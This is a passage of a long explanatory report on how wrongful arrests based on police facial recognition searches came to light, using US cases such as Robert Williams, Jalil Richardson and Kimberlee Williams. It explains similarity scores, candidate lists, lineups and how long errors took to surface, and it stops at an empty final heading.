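# How wrongful facial recognition arrests came to light, and what they show about detecting AI failures

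## How a facial recognition search leads to an arrest

Facial recognition software measures how similar two pictures of faces are. Police use it mainly to identify strangers, such as someone filmed by a shop's security camera, by comparing their picture with photographs of people whose names police know. Sometimes the search points to the wrong person, and sometimes police then arrest that person. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, puts the number of publicly known cases in the United States at fifteen in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which sets out one side's allegations in a Florida lawsuit. Britain had a case in January 2026, according to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology.

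These arrests are a useful record of how an AI system's failures come to light once people rely on it. The software's output doesn't show which results are wrong, so a person has to notice the error. Who can notice it depends on how a search leads to an arrest.

### From probe image to candidate list

In criminal investigations, police usually run retrospective searches, which use a stored image after the event. An officer submits a picture of the unknown person, known as the probe image. The software finds the face and turns its features into a set of numbers called a template. It compares this template with those of the photographs in a gallery of known people and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then returns the highest-scoring photographs as a candidate list.

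Galleries differ in size and in whose photographs they include. The New York Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2026) policy limits searches to arrest and parole photographs unless senior officials approve an exception. According to the ACLU, Florida's FACES system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driver's licence photographs, so a Floridian with no criminal record can turn up in a search. Britain's Police National Database has over 16.5 million facial records.

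The number of photographs a search returns also varies. The FBI's system returns between two and fifty, with a default of twenty, according to the *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), published by the US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. An expert affidavit posted online by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2019) describes lists of 200 or more at the NYPD at the time. The search that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams in 2020 returned 243 photographs, and the examiner chose the ninth.

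In live facial recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people wanted by the police or the courts. An officer standing nearby gets the alert and decides what to do. According to POST, police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces live in 2024 and ran 252,798 retrospective searches. When a live alert is wrong, the officer can check the person's identity on the spot. A retrospective search usually picks out someone who is elsewhere and doesn't know about the search, and months may pass before police come to their door.

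### Why a search nearly always returns somebody

If the gallery holds no picture of the culprit, the software still ranks the photographs that look most like the probe image, and all of them show the wrong person. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) makes this point, citing earlier test reports. Police cannot know beforehand whether the culprit is in the gallery, which is partly why they search it.

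A system can have a threshold score below which it returns nothing, so that many searches for people outside the gallery come back empty. Investigators have tended not to use one. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, which covers one-to-many tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) describe the threshold in investigative work as "effectively 0", because a human is supposed to review the whole list. The FBI's system is designed to always return candidates. DHS, DOJ and OSTP nonetheless recommend that police use a minimum threshold and accept an empty result when nobody reaches it, except in emergencies. Practice varies, and Garvie (2023), writing for defence lawyers, reports that searches return anywhere from no candidates to hundreds.

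Larger galleries make the wrong candidates look more convincing. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of this effect. As a gallery grows, the scores of true matches stay about the same, but the scores of non-mates (people other than the one in the probe image) drift upwards, because a larger gallery is more likely to include someone who closely resembles the person in the image.

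The arithmetic is simple when a system does have a threshold. Call the false match rate *f*: the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Each innocent person in the gallery stays below it with probability 1 − *f*. For a gallery of *N* people that does not include the culprit, the chance that at least one innocent person clears the threshold is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

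which is the formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*.

A hypothetical system with a false match rate of one in a million, searching a gallery of 100,000 people, would produce a false match in about 9.5 percent of searches for someone who is not there. With a gallery of 10 million, the same software would produce one in 99.995 percent of such searches and return an average of ten innocent people per search. With the threshold at zero, the false match rate becomes 1 and every search returns somebody, whatever the size of the gallery.

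Good algorithms produce far fewer than one false match per million comparisons, at least on good photographs. Grother and colleagues searched police mugshots against a gallery of 12 million people. The two best algorithms could hold false positives to about one search in 400, or one in roughly five billion comparisons, before they began to miss many more true matches. Those results are from 2021, and the photographs were much cleaner than a typical still from a security camera. NIST warns that the formula fails for some algorithms, which adjust their scores so that false positives do not rise with the size of the gallery. These low false positive rates depend on a threshold, so they don't apply to a search on a system without one.

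### What a "93 percent match" means

A detective in the case of Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested in 2024, noted "a 93% match on facial features". That figure does not mean there was a 93 percent chance that Dillon was the man on camera, though it is easy to read it that way.

A similarity score measures how close two templates are, on a scale chosen by the software's maker. Some systems show a percentage, others a number up to 1,000, and some agencies hide the score altogether. NIST notes in an annex to its demographic tests that scores are specific to each algorithm and cannot be compared across algorithms. A score can also differ widely from the probability that a match is correct. The live system used by London's Metropolitan Police discards anything that scores below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so reading 0.6 as a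 60 percent chance of being right would have understated its accuracy. In a search of a huge gallery with a blurred image, even a much higher score can overstate the chance that a match is correct.

To turn a score into a probability, one needs to know how many innocent people would score as high and how likely the culprit was to be in the gallery. Suppose that, in the invented system above, there is an even chance that the gallery includes the culprit, that the culprit always clears the threshold when present, and that an examiner picks at random among those who clear it. In the gallery of 100,000, the person picked is the culprit about 87 percent of the time. In the gallery of 10 million, the figure is about 5 percent, and it would be only 10 percent if the culprit were certain to be there. A competent examiner should do better than a random pick, since the true match, if there is one,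 will often rank near the top, but the same score can still go with very different odds.

Those odds concern only whether the suspect is the person on camera. Comparing faces cannot establish whether that person committed the crime.

### The examiner's choice and the lead

A person must then review the list. The NYPD's written procedures require a trained investigator to check that the request is for a permitted use and that the image is good enough to search, then compare each candidate with the probe image feature by feature, including ears, hairline and scars. Colleagues review the investigator's choice, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The detective who requested the search receives either a "possible match report" or a notice that the search found no one.

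Examiners sometimes reject the whole list. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that one of nine searches Detroit police ran in 2025 produced a lead. The examiner's review is the first good opportunity to catch a false match, but it is hard even for professionals. Argueta and colleagues cite an experiment in which passport examiners, looking at the eight most similar faces from a gallery of over a million, gave the right answer about 70 percent of the time. Other examiners did worse with longer lists. They also did worse with better software, because the wrong faces it returns are harder to tell from the right one.

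The examiner's result is officially an investigative lead, which may direct an inquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest. Michigan's state police print "This document is not a positive identification" in capitals at the top of their report. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* has the same rule, as do the NYPD and the FBI. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* described the FBI's policy in early 2026.

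To arrest someone, American police need probable cause, a factual basis for believing that this person committed this crime. Ranking first in a facial recognition search cannot provide it, because someone would rank first even if the culprit's photo were not in the database. With DNA, by comparison, police can use a match between a crime-scene profile and one in the national database to seek a warrant for a fresh sample from the suspect, which a laboratory then tests. DHS, DOJ and OSTP describe this second test for DNA, but for facial recognition they recommend corroboration and leave its form largely to the agency using the search.

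A policy that forbids police to rely on the search alone is weak if it doesn't specify what other evidence would be enough. The written order in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, calls search results "strictly investigative leads," but the ACLU alleges that it gives no concrete guidance on how to corroborate or rule out a lead.

### From the lead to the arrest

By the ACLU's count, police showed a witness a photo lineup in more than half of the fifteen American cases. American lineups typically include one photo of the suspect and five of "fillers", people police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, the detective seems to have a second piece of evidence that agrees with the facial recognition match.

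A witness's identification of the suspect in a lineup is much less independent of the facial recognition search than it looks. The software selected the suspect because he resembles the person on camera, and police then chose the fillers because they resemble the suspect. An innocent suspect is therefore probably the closest likeness to the culprit in the lineup, and a witness who remembers the culprit will tend to pick him. The ACLU argues that the witness then merely repeats the software's error. That slightly overstates the general case, since a witness can still reject everyone and a pick carries some information. But a pick is poor evidence that the search was right, because witnesses are also more likely than usual to pick a suspect whom the search wrongly matched. Argueta and colleagues have since found this effect in an experiment with students.

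American psychologists' guidelines on eyewitness evidence ask police to have evidence-based grounds for suspicion before putting anyone in a lineup. Indiana goes further, with a law that took effect in 2026 and bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect they identified by facial recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

Some detectives skip the lineup and have an officer compare the pictures by eye. According to the ACLU, this happened before the arrests of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland. The objection to lineups also applies here, because the software has already selected people who look like the person in the original image.

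The detective then sets out the case in a sworn statement, and a judge who finds probable cause in it signs an arrest warrant. The judge sees what the detective chose to include. The officers who make the arrest may know even less about the case. In 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited.

### Who could notice the mistake

The person who runs the search can see that the probe image is dark or blurred, and that other candidates scored nearly as high, but doesn't know where the candidate was on the day of the crime. The detective can find out from phone records, an employer or a conversation, and is better placed than anyone else in the police to stop the error before an arrest. But by then the detective also has a name and a score, which can lead to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own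 judgement. Because of this risk, DHS, DOJ and OSTP suggest that agencies consider unranked lists, or hiding the scores by default.

Judges and prosecutors work mostly from the case file, so they can notice weak evidence but can rarely tell that the search picked out the wrong person. Arresting officers can compare the person in front of them with the probe image, the picture submitted for the search, if they have it. The people who run a shared database are even further removed from the arrest. The FBI logs what it sends to which agency but does not keep the probe image, so it could not repeat a doubtful search from its own records.

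A person who is wrongly arrested knows at once that police have made a mistake, but usually does not know that software was involved. The people who know about the search have no particular reason to think it went wrong.

### Clearance, attribution and publication

Three separate things have to happen for the public to learn of a facial recognition error. The authorities have to drop the case against the wrongly arrested person (clearance), that person or a lawyer has to learn that facial recognition played a part (attribution), and the case has to become publicly known as a facial recognition error (publication).

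A prosecutor can drop a charge because the defendant's alibi holds up, without anyone mentioning the facial recognition search. Tracing a wrongful arrest to the search depends on what the police hand over. The NYPD has committed to giving search results to prosecutors, who pass them to defendants under criminal disclosure rules. A 2024 Maryland law requires the authorities to tell defendants when a search generated a lead that police acted on, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. But if the charge is dropped early, the case may end before anyone discloses the search.

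The events do not always come in that order. A defendant may learn of the search during the prosecution and try to use it to fight the charge. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives arrested in 2015 after a search, said the software had misidentified him, but according to the ACLU, he could not get enough information about the system to argue this properly. News coverage can also come long after a case ends. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019 and prosecutors dropped the charges within weeks, but the press did not report the case until July 2020.

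Oliver learned that a facial recognition search had led to his arrest. If a wrongly arrested person is released after a night in custody and never learns about the search, the case is recorded only as a dropped charge and is missing from any count of software errors.

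## What showed that the wrong person had been arrested

The documented wrongful arrests are like medical case reports, which each describe one patient in detail. They can show that something happens and suggest how, but they can't show how often. For each arrest, the useful questions are which fact contradicted the facial recognition match and who provided it.

The accounts vary widely in detail. Yu and Wessler, who work on surveillance at the ACLU, list fourteen American cases with their places and dates, and for some they also name the fact that contradicted the identification. They give no such fact for Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, whom Phoenix police arrested in October 2024, or for Beau Burgess, whom Orlando police arrested in August 2025. The ACLU links Burgess's arrest to Florida's FACES system, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial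 Recognition*. The fullest account is of Robert Williams's case, because he sued.

### Robert Williams

On October 2, 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. They were worth about $3,800, according to KPBS's *'The Computer Got It Wrong'* (2020). In the complaint it filed for Williams, the ACLU alleged that the thief spent two minutes in the shop, wore a baseball cap and had his back to the cameras for most of that time. It also alleged that a salesperson spoke with him face to face for about 25 seconds in good light.

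Detroit police did nothing with the case for five months. In March 2019, a detective picked a dark, blurred still from the video, and an analyst forwarded it to the Michigan State Police for a search. The search matched the still to a photo from Williams's expired driver's licence, and the state police sent back a report naming him. The report left out the similarity score and the other candidates, and Detroit police didn't ask for them.

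A second detective took over in May. He tried to show a photo lineup to people who had been in the shop, but Shinola did not want to force its employees to appear in court. In July he showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not been there. A colleague had already told her that facial recognition had found a match. She compared the lineup photographs with a still she had brought and picked Williams.

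The detective wrote his warrant request the same day. He mentioned a facial recognition "hit" but did not describe the quality of the image or say that the contractor had witnessed nothing. He also did not give the video to the prosecutors or the magistrate. The magistrate signed the warrant in August 2019. Nobody had asked where Williams was at the time of the theft. According to the ACLU, he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

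On January 9, 2020, police arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his family. They held him for about 30 hours, and for most of that time nobody told him what he was accused of doing. His lawyer at his first hearing didn't know what he was accused of stealing either.

After that hearing, two officers came to question him, mainly about other thefts. They were not the investigators on the Shinola case. One showed him the still from the shop. Williams said it wasn't him and held the picture next to his face. Williams (2021) told a congressional committee in *Testimony of Robert Williams* that the officers looked at each other and one said that "the computer must have gotten it wrong". The officers also showed him the state police report, with the still and his old licence photograph side by side.

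Williams therefore learned of the search in the same conversation in which police first saw their mistake. He told Congress that he would not have known about the software if the officers hadn't "let it slip". The officers said they had no authority to release him, and he spent about eight more hours in custody before he got out on bond. Two weeks later, prosecutors dismissed the charge without prejudice, which meant they could bring it again. According to the ACLU, no one told him that the reason was a false match.

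### Differences that a face search ignores

In some cases, the person arrested looked clearly different from the suspect. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in July 2019, had tattoos covering both arms, which Yu and Wessler list as a visible difference from the suspect in the image. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man they were looking for. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her.

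Facts like these are valuable because the software didn't use them. It compares only faces, so someone it wrongly picks out will often differ from the culprit in height, weight or tattoos.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that after a search there is an even chance that the suspect is the man on camera, and that police know roughly how tall that man is. The culprit would fit the height estimate 95 percent of the time, and an innocent lookalike 40 percent of the time. Among 100 culprits and 100 innocent lookalikes, 5 culprits and 60 innocent people would not fit, so a suspect who doesn't fit has only about an 8 percent chance of being the culprit. If a witness at a lineup would pick the culprit 60 percent of the time and an innocent lookalike 40 percent of the time, a pick would raise the chance of guilt only from 50 to 60 percent.

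Checking a suspect's height or tattoos takes minutes, but police can make an arrest without anyone doing it. A lineup of head-and-shoulders photographs doesn't show height, and arresting officers may have no picture or description of the perpetrator to compare the suspect with. In Robert Williams's case, the error came out the first time officers had both him and the surveillance still in front of them.

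### Time sheets against two eyewitnesses

A man in Jacksonville, Florida, tried to register a car he had just bought and learned it was stolen. Police obtained video from the supermarket car park where he bought it, and the seller had left behind a fake Georgia identity card. An officer used facial recognition, which gave an 85 percent match to Jalil Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina.

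The buyer then picked Richardson out of a photo lineup, and the buyer's brother, who had been at the sale, separately did the same. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office says both men had spent about 30 minutes with the seller, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). A judge signed a warrant. At a later hearing, with Richardson and his lawyer in the room, the buyer identified him again and a second judge found probable cause. Prosecutors filed charges.

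The case ended when Richardson's lawyer produced time sheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina when the car changed hands. By then he had spent nearly three months in jail, as Action News Jax first reported, including more than 50 days in Jacksonville. He also lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children, according to *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest* (Oladeji, 2026).

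Richardson's case went through more checks than most, and every check before the time sheets supported the mistaken identification. The witnesses were good by the usual standards, since they had spent half an hour with the seller. But the lineups and the courtroom identification only retested the likeness that the software had already found. The buyer's identification in court added even less independent evidence, because he had already picked Richardson's photograph.

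The time sheets were a different kind of evidence because they showed where Richardson had been. They also came from someone other than the accused, which matters when police already believe they have the right person. Robert Dillon, by contrast, told police he had been more than 300 miles from the crime, and they used the facial recognition match to discount his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

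The sheriff's office objected to news reports that blamed AI. It called "police AI misidentification" a catchy headline that left out the context, and said it was wrong to assume that facial recognition had been the deciding factor. According to the office's account, reported by Action News Jax, the software only helped develop a possible suspect, and the warrant was based on the witnesses and other evidence.

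The software was not solely responsible for Richardson's arrest, because two people who had met the seller also wrongly picked him from a lineup. Better software alone would not have fixed an investigation in which, by Richardson's account, nobody checked whether he had been in Florida. But the sheriff's office confirms that the facial recognition search made him a suspect. Without it, a man in Charlotte would have been very unlikely to end up in a Jacksonville lineup. Prosecutors also relied on the 85 percent match, telling Action News Jax that it and the two identifications together were enough for probable cause.

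The sheriff's office also described the similarity score as "a probability rating" of how similar the patterns in two photographs are, although such a score is not a probability. When reporters asked what score the office considers high enough to pursue a lead, it said it was still working on an answer.

### A wife's word and untested evidence

Maryland transit police arrested Alonzo Sawyer in March 2022. His wife challenged the match, insisting that the man in the pictures was someone else. People are much better at recognising a familiar face in poor footage than at matching two pictures of a stranger, so a relative may be a better judge than a trained examiner. Police have reason to be sceptical, because a wife may also want to protect her husband. Her objection is strongest when it includes something police can check, such as his height or the way he walks.

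Physical evidence can contradict a match without relying on anyone's loyalty or eye for faces. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, had sent DNA and fingerprints for analysis before they arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019. According to Yu and Wessler, the results would have pointed to someone else, but police did not wait for them. Of all the facts that contradicted a match in these cases, this one was the easiest for the authorities to find without the accused's help, since they only had to delay the arrest.

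Police can compare a suspect's fingerprints or DNA with those from a crime scene only if they collected some there. While Robert Williams was in custody, a staff member told him that his fingerprints might clear him, and he waited overnight hoping they would. According to the ACLU, the detectives had taken no fingerprints or DNA from the shop, so they had nothing to compare his with. They did have a licence plate from other thefts that the detective thought the same man had committed. Nothing connected the plate to Williams, and the detective left this out of the warrant request.

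### How the authorities explained the errors

Police and prosecutors have explained these arrests in different ways. The officer who questioned Robert Williams blamed the computer. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, blamed the detective, whose work he called "clearly sloppy, sloppy". The Jacksonville sheriff's office pointed to the witnesses and the judges.

Each explanation leads to a different response. If the computer was at fault, the remedy is to improve the software or stop using it. If one detective was careless, the department can discipline or retrain him and keep running searches. If witnesses and judges all agreed, the police may conclude that they did nothing wrong. In Williams's case, the officer and the chief were both right, because the search returned the wrong man and the detective then failed to do the work that would have revealed the mistake.

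Another Jacksonville case shows that an error can still leave little trace when the authorities acknowledge it. A deputy arrested a father of two on charges of soliciting a child online, a crime he had not committed. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) calls him Nick and reports that the arrest cost him $45,000. A court also separated him from his daughter for a time. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) attributes the arrest to the deputy's overreliance on facial recognition.

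Webster-Bass asked why the deputy was not on the local Brady list, which names officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. A spokesperson for the State Attorney's Office, which keeps the list, replied that officers generally go on it for dishonesty or an arrest, "not for mistakes". The rule is defensible for a list about credibility, and Webster-Bass reports that the deputy did not act dishonestly. But the rule also means that the list won't show a wrongful arrest that resulted from trusting a search too much.

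A judge also ordered the authorities to expunge Nick's case, or remove it from the record. Expungement protects an innocent person from employers and landlords who look up old charges, but it also removes the documents that would let a researcher find the error later. One police report survived because the authorities failed to expunge it.

In June 2026, before reporters published Nick's story, the State Attorney's Office said it had identified two cases, Richardson's and Dillon's, in which the sheriff's facial recognition had helped lead investigators to the wrong suspect. Prosecutors could give a number, which is a good sign, but within four months reporters had described a third person whom Jacksonville officers had wrongly arrested.

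### Whether the operator or the vendor noticed first

In these accounts, the accused, a relative or a lawyer usually objected that police had arrested the wrong person. No account credits the software's maker, or the examiner who ran the search, with discovering the mistake. The officers who saw the mistake in Robert Williams's case had no part in the search and saw it only after he held up the picture.

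A list of wrongful arrests contains only the errors that examiners missed. When an examiner rejects a wrong candidate, no arrest follows, so the list can't show how often examiners catch errors.

After an examiner passes on a lead, however, the people who run the software may never hear what became of it. In Robert Williams's case, the state police ran the search and the city police made the arrest. The state police's system came from DataWorks, which provides software for running other companies' face-matching algorithms. None of these companies could have learned of the error unless the police told them or the press reported it. In Kimberlee Williams's case, somebody on an email list for police and private investigators ran the search, and the detectives were never told who.

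The state police had one warning sign in Robert Williams's case. Michigan also held a newer licence photograph of him, and according to the ACLU, it did not come up as a likely match. An examiner could have noticed this without leaving the office, and it was a reason to doubt the match. It did not prove an error, because a search using a dark still of a man looking down might find one photograph of the right man and miss another.

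Detroit police could have caught the mistake when they tightened their rules on facial recognition. In April 2019, a month after the search, the department's intelligence unit began requiring examiners to check the quality of probe images and a second examiner to review each lead. In September, the department banned facial recognition in cases of non-violent theft. Neither change led police to review older leads, so the warrant for Williams stayed active. Police arrested him in January 2020 based on a search that their rules by then prohibited.

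The department's leadership had low expectations of the software. Craig said it would misidentify people 96 percent of the time if police used it alone. His figure was not a measurement, but if the department believed the error rate was anywhere near that high, it had good reason to recheck the leads it was already acting on.

Operators can find their own errors more easily when an officer checks each match on the spot. London's Metropolitan Police does this with its live system and counts the wrong alerts. Matches from a retrospective search can't be checked as quickly, and the British error of January 2026 became known only after an arrest.

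### The people these cases leave out

When Robert Williams's arrest became public, the ACLU's *Man Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart* called it "the first known case" in the United States. The ACLU said at the time that there were probably many more cases that nobody knew about. There were at least two, since police had already arrested Parks and Oliver.

The cases that become known probably differ from those that don't. Yu and Wessler name four people whom police arrested for crimes committed far from where they lived: Kimberlee Williams, Randal Quran Reid, Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps. Richardson is a fifth. This pattern could arise because large galleries include people from all over a state or the country, or because distance makes innocence much easier to prove. A man who was at work in another state can prove he was there, but one who lives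 ten minutes from the shop and spent the evening alone at home has no evidence to offer. We can't tell from the known cases how much each explanation contributes.

The same goes for the other facts that exposed these errors. An innocent person may be of average height, have no tattoos, and have no employer who keeps time sheets, and police may have collected no DNA. Without any such evidence, the accused can only deny the charge, which a guilty person might also do.

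Some people in that position may plead guilty. Someone who can't afford bail may lose a job or a home while waiting for trial, as Richardson did, and a plea bargain that brings quick release can look better than months in jail. After a guilty plea, no one has a reason to re-examine the match. Police would count the case as solved and the search as a success, even though it picked out an innocent person.

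## How long it took for the errors to become known

Robert Williams found out about the facial recognition search the day after his arrest, and the public found out five months later. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in June 2021, and she learned of the search in her case only years after she left jail. Her case became public in April 2026.

The table below gives dates for the fifteen American cases in the ACLU's count and one more from Kentucky. Yu and Wessler give fourteen of the names and most of the arrest dates. The fifteenth person is presumably Jalil Richardson, because the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the count at fifteen a week after reporters told his story. The Kentucky case, Alain Vizcay Osorio's, comes from ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

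Many publication dates come from a letter that the ACLU (2026) sent to the police chief of Montgomery County, Maryland. The letter cites articles in The New York Times, the Detroit Free Press, The New Yorker and the Reno Gazette Journal. Because these articles were not always the first to report a case, "by" marks the latest date the case could have become public. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) first reported Christopher Gatlin's case, and Gall (2026) credits WDAY, a television station in Fargo, with the first report on Angela Lipps. A dash marks missing information.

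| Person and state seeking the arrest | Arrest | Time in custody | Case dropped | Public | Report or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | Feb 2019 | 10 days | — | By Jan 2021 | The New York Times |
| Michael Oliver, Michigan | Jul 2019 | — | Within weeks | Jul 2020 | Detroit Free Press |
| Robert Williams, Michigan | Jan 9, 2020 | About 30 hours | Jan 2020 | Jun 2020 | The New York Times |
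| Kimberlee Williams, Maryland | Jun 23, 2021 | 177 days | Oct 14 to Dec 17, 2021 | Apr 2026 | ACLU, The Washington Post |
| Christopher Gatlin, Missouri | Aug 2021 | About 16 months (disputed) | Mar 2024 | Jan 2025 | The Washington Post |
| Alonzo Sawyer, Maryland | Mar 2022 | — | — | By Nov 2023 | The New Yorker |
| Randal Quran Reid, Louisiana | Nov 25, 2022 | 6 days | Released Dec 1, 2022 | By Mar 2023 | The New York Times |
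| Porcha Woodruff, Michigan | Feb 2023 | — | — | By Aug 2023 | The New York Times |
| Jason Killinger, Nevada | Sep 2023 | — | — | By Mar 2026 | Reno Gazette Journal |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky | 2024 | — | 2025 | By Nov 2026 | Court ruling |
| Robert Dillon, Florida | Aug 2024 | 1 night | Months later | By Apr 2026 | ACLU list |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, Arizona | Oct 2024 | — | — | By Apr 2026 | ACLU list |
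| Trevis Williams, New York | Apr 2025 | — | — | By Apr 2026 | ACLU list |
| Angela Lipps, North Dakota | Jul 14, 2025 | 163 days | Dec 23, 2025 | Mar 2026 | WDAY |
| Beau Burgess, Florida | Aug 2025 | — | — | By Apr 2026 | ACLU list |
| Jalil Richardson, Florida | — | Nearly 3 months | About a week before publication | Jun 2026 | Action News Jax |

The table leaves out Jason Vernau, who spent three days in jail in Miami in July 2024. The Washington Post counts him as wrongly arrested, but the software had correctly identified him as the man in the video. The bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer.

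Time in custody is known for eight people and ranges from one night for Dillon to about 16 months for Gatlin. The median is about a month and a half, but nobody's stay was close to that. Four people got out within ten days, including Parks, who was held for ten days according to FindLaw, and Reid, based on the dates in BET's *Black Man Sues For Wrongful Arrest After Facial Recognition Software Misidentified Him*. The other four spent nearly three months or longer in jail. Most of the unknown stays were probably short, since Wessler told 740 The Fan that many of those jailed get out within a few days to a few weeks.

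The time from arrest to clearance can be worked out for seven people, if Reid's release counts as the end of his case. The median is about three months, and the range is from six days for Reid to 31 months for Gatlin. For the same seven people, the median time from clearance to publication is five months. The shortest is about a week for Richardson, based on WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*, and the longest is 52 months for Kimberlee Williams.

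For fourteen people, the time from arrest to publication ranged from at most four months, for Reid, to almost 58 months, for Kimberlee Williams. The median was no more than 15 months. Some of the "by" dates may be far too late, but not all of them are. Killinger, for example, was not among the eight people The Washington Post knew of in January 2025, so his case probably took at least 16 months to become public.

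These medians are also biased towards quick discoveries. A 2025 arrest can be in the table only if the case became known by late 2026, so any that takes five years to emerge is missing. The short delays in the most recent cases are therefore not evidence that detection has improved.

Measuring from the arrest also leaves out an earlier delay. Police had the match to Kimberlee Williams more than fifteen months before her arrest.

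### Kimberlee Williams and the lost search

In December 2019, a woman used forged checks to withdraw about $17,000 over two days from a SunTrust bank in Potomac, Maryland. Similar frauds took place at branches in two other Maryland counties. An investigator at the bank posted stills from the security footage on CrimeDex, an online network where police and company investigators share pictures of suspects.

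Someone replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Lawton, Oklahoma. CrimeDex's founder said in The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report, that CrimeDex does not run facial recognition searches itself. Another member could have run the picture through a program and sent back the result. Nobody has publicly established who did, or which program they used.

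Each time someone then passed the match on, they left out more about how it had been made. In a memo of March 3, 2020, the bank investigator told Montgomery County police that a reply to his alert had "suggested, using facial recognition software," that Williams was the suspect. He said that a comparison with her arrest photos had confirmed it. According to the ACLU, he did not say who had made the comparison, which still image had been searched or how many other candidates the search had returned. About a week later he wrote to police in the other two counties, Prince George's and Anne Arundel, that the woman in their cases "was recognized" as Williams from the Montgomery case. He did not mention software.

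In April 2020, a Montgomery detective wrote to colleagues that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and that he would get a separate verification. The ACLU found no sign that anyone got one. A second detective applied for the charges and wrote that "the bank investigator developed Williams as the suspect". He added that he had compared the photographs himself and that Williams had an earlier arrest in Oklahoma for bad checks.

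A court official reading that application would have seen an identification made by a bank and checked by a detective. All three counties charged her in 2020. Their cases all depended on one reply from an unknown person, but they could look like three investigations reaching the same conclusion.

Williams found out about the warrants on June 23, 2021, when she joined her daughter on a food delivery to an army base and the guards checked her identity card. She spent about three weeks in jail in Oklahoma before a Maryland officer came for her. In an interview that July, she offered to take a polygraph test and said relatives could confirm where she had been, but the officer told her, "It's very obvious it's you."

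Her children found her a lawyer, who lined up alibi witnesses, and Montgomery prosecutors dropped their case on October 14. Officers then moved her to the Prince George's County jail, because the other two counties still had charges based on the same match. Those prosecutors dropped their cases on December 13 and 17, so she spent 64 more days in jail after Montgomery dropped its case.

Even then she did not know why police had suspected her. She learned about the software years later, and neither the ACLU nor The Daily Record says how she found out. By the time the ACLU wrote to the three police departments in April 2026, the three-year limit for a malicious prosecution claim had passed and the authorities had expunged her case records.

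### Christopher Gatlin and the victim's doubts

Gatlin's lawyer learned of the facial recognition search from a police report, but Gatlin's case still took 31 months to end. Two men had beaten a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis in late 2020. Feldman had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. After months without progress, a detective submitted a blurred still of a man in a hood and a surgical mask to a regional database of more than 250,000 mugshots. The search returned several names, including Gatlin's.

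On August 9, 2021, three officers showed Feldman a photo lineup. He told them he remembered very little, put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. One officer then asked him to picture the two men in a stocking cap, and Feldman chose Gatlin. According to The Washington Post, that choice was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint six days later. In the complaint, they wrote only that Gatlin "has been identified".

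Police first approached Gatlin eight months after the attack. He thought he had been at home with his family on the day it happened but had no proof. He couldn't pay a $75,000 cash bond, so he went to jail.

When police arrested Gatlin, they already had the evidence that would end the case, an officer's body-camera video of the lineup. A police report that went to both prosecution and defence mentioned the video, but the prosecutor said he learned of it only when an officer brought it up under oath, months after the arrest. A judge watched it in February 2024 and ruled that the identification could not be used. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March.

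Reports differ on how long Gatlin was in jail. The Washington Post, which drew on court records and interviews, says 16 months. The Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged* says 17, and ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026) says about two years. Gatlin was out on conditional release until he cut off his ankle monitor and was returned to jail, so his time in custody was shorter than his prosecution. ID Tech may have reported the length of the prosecution instead. The Post's figure has the best support, though only the jail's booking records could settle the exact length.

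### Angela Lipps and the five months

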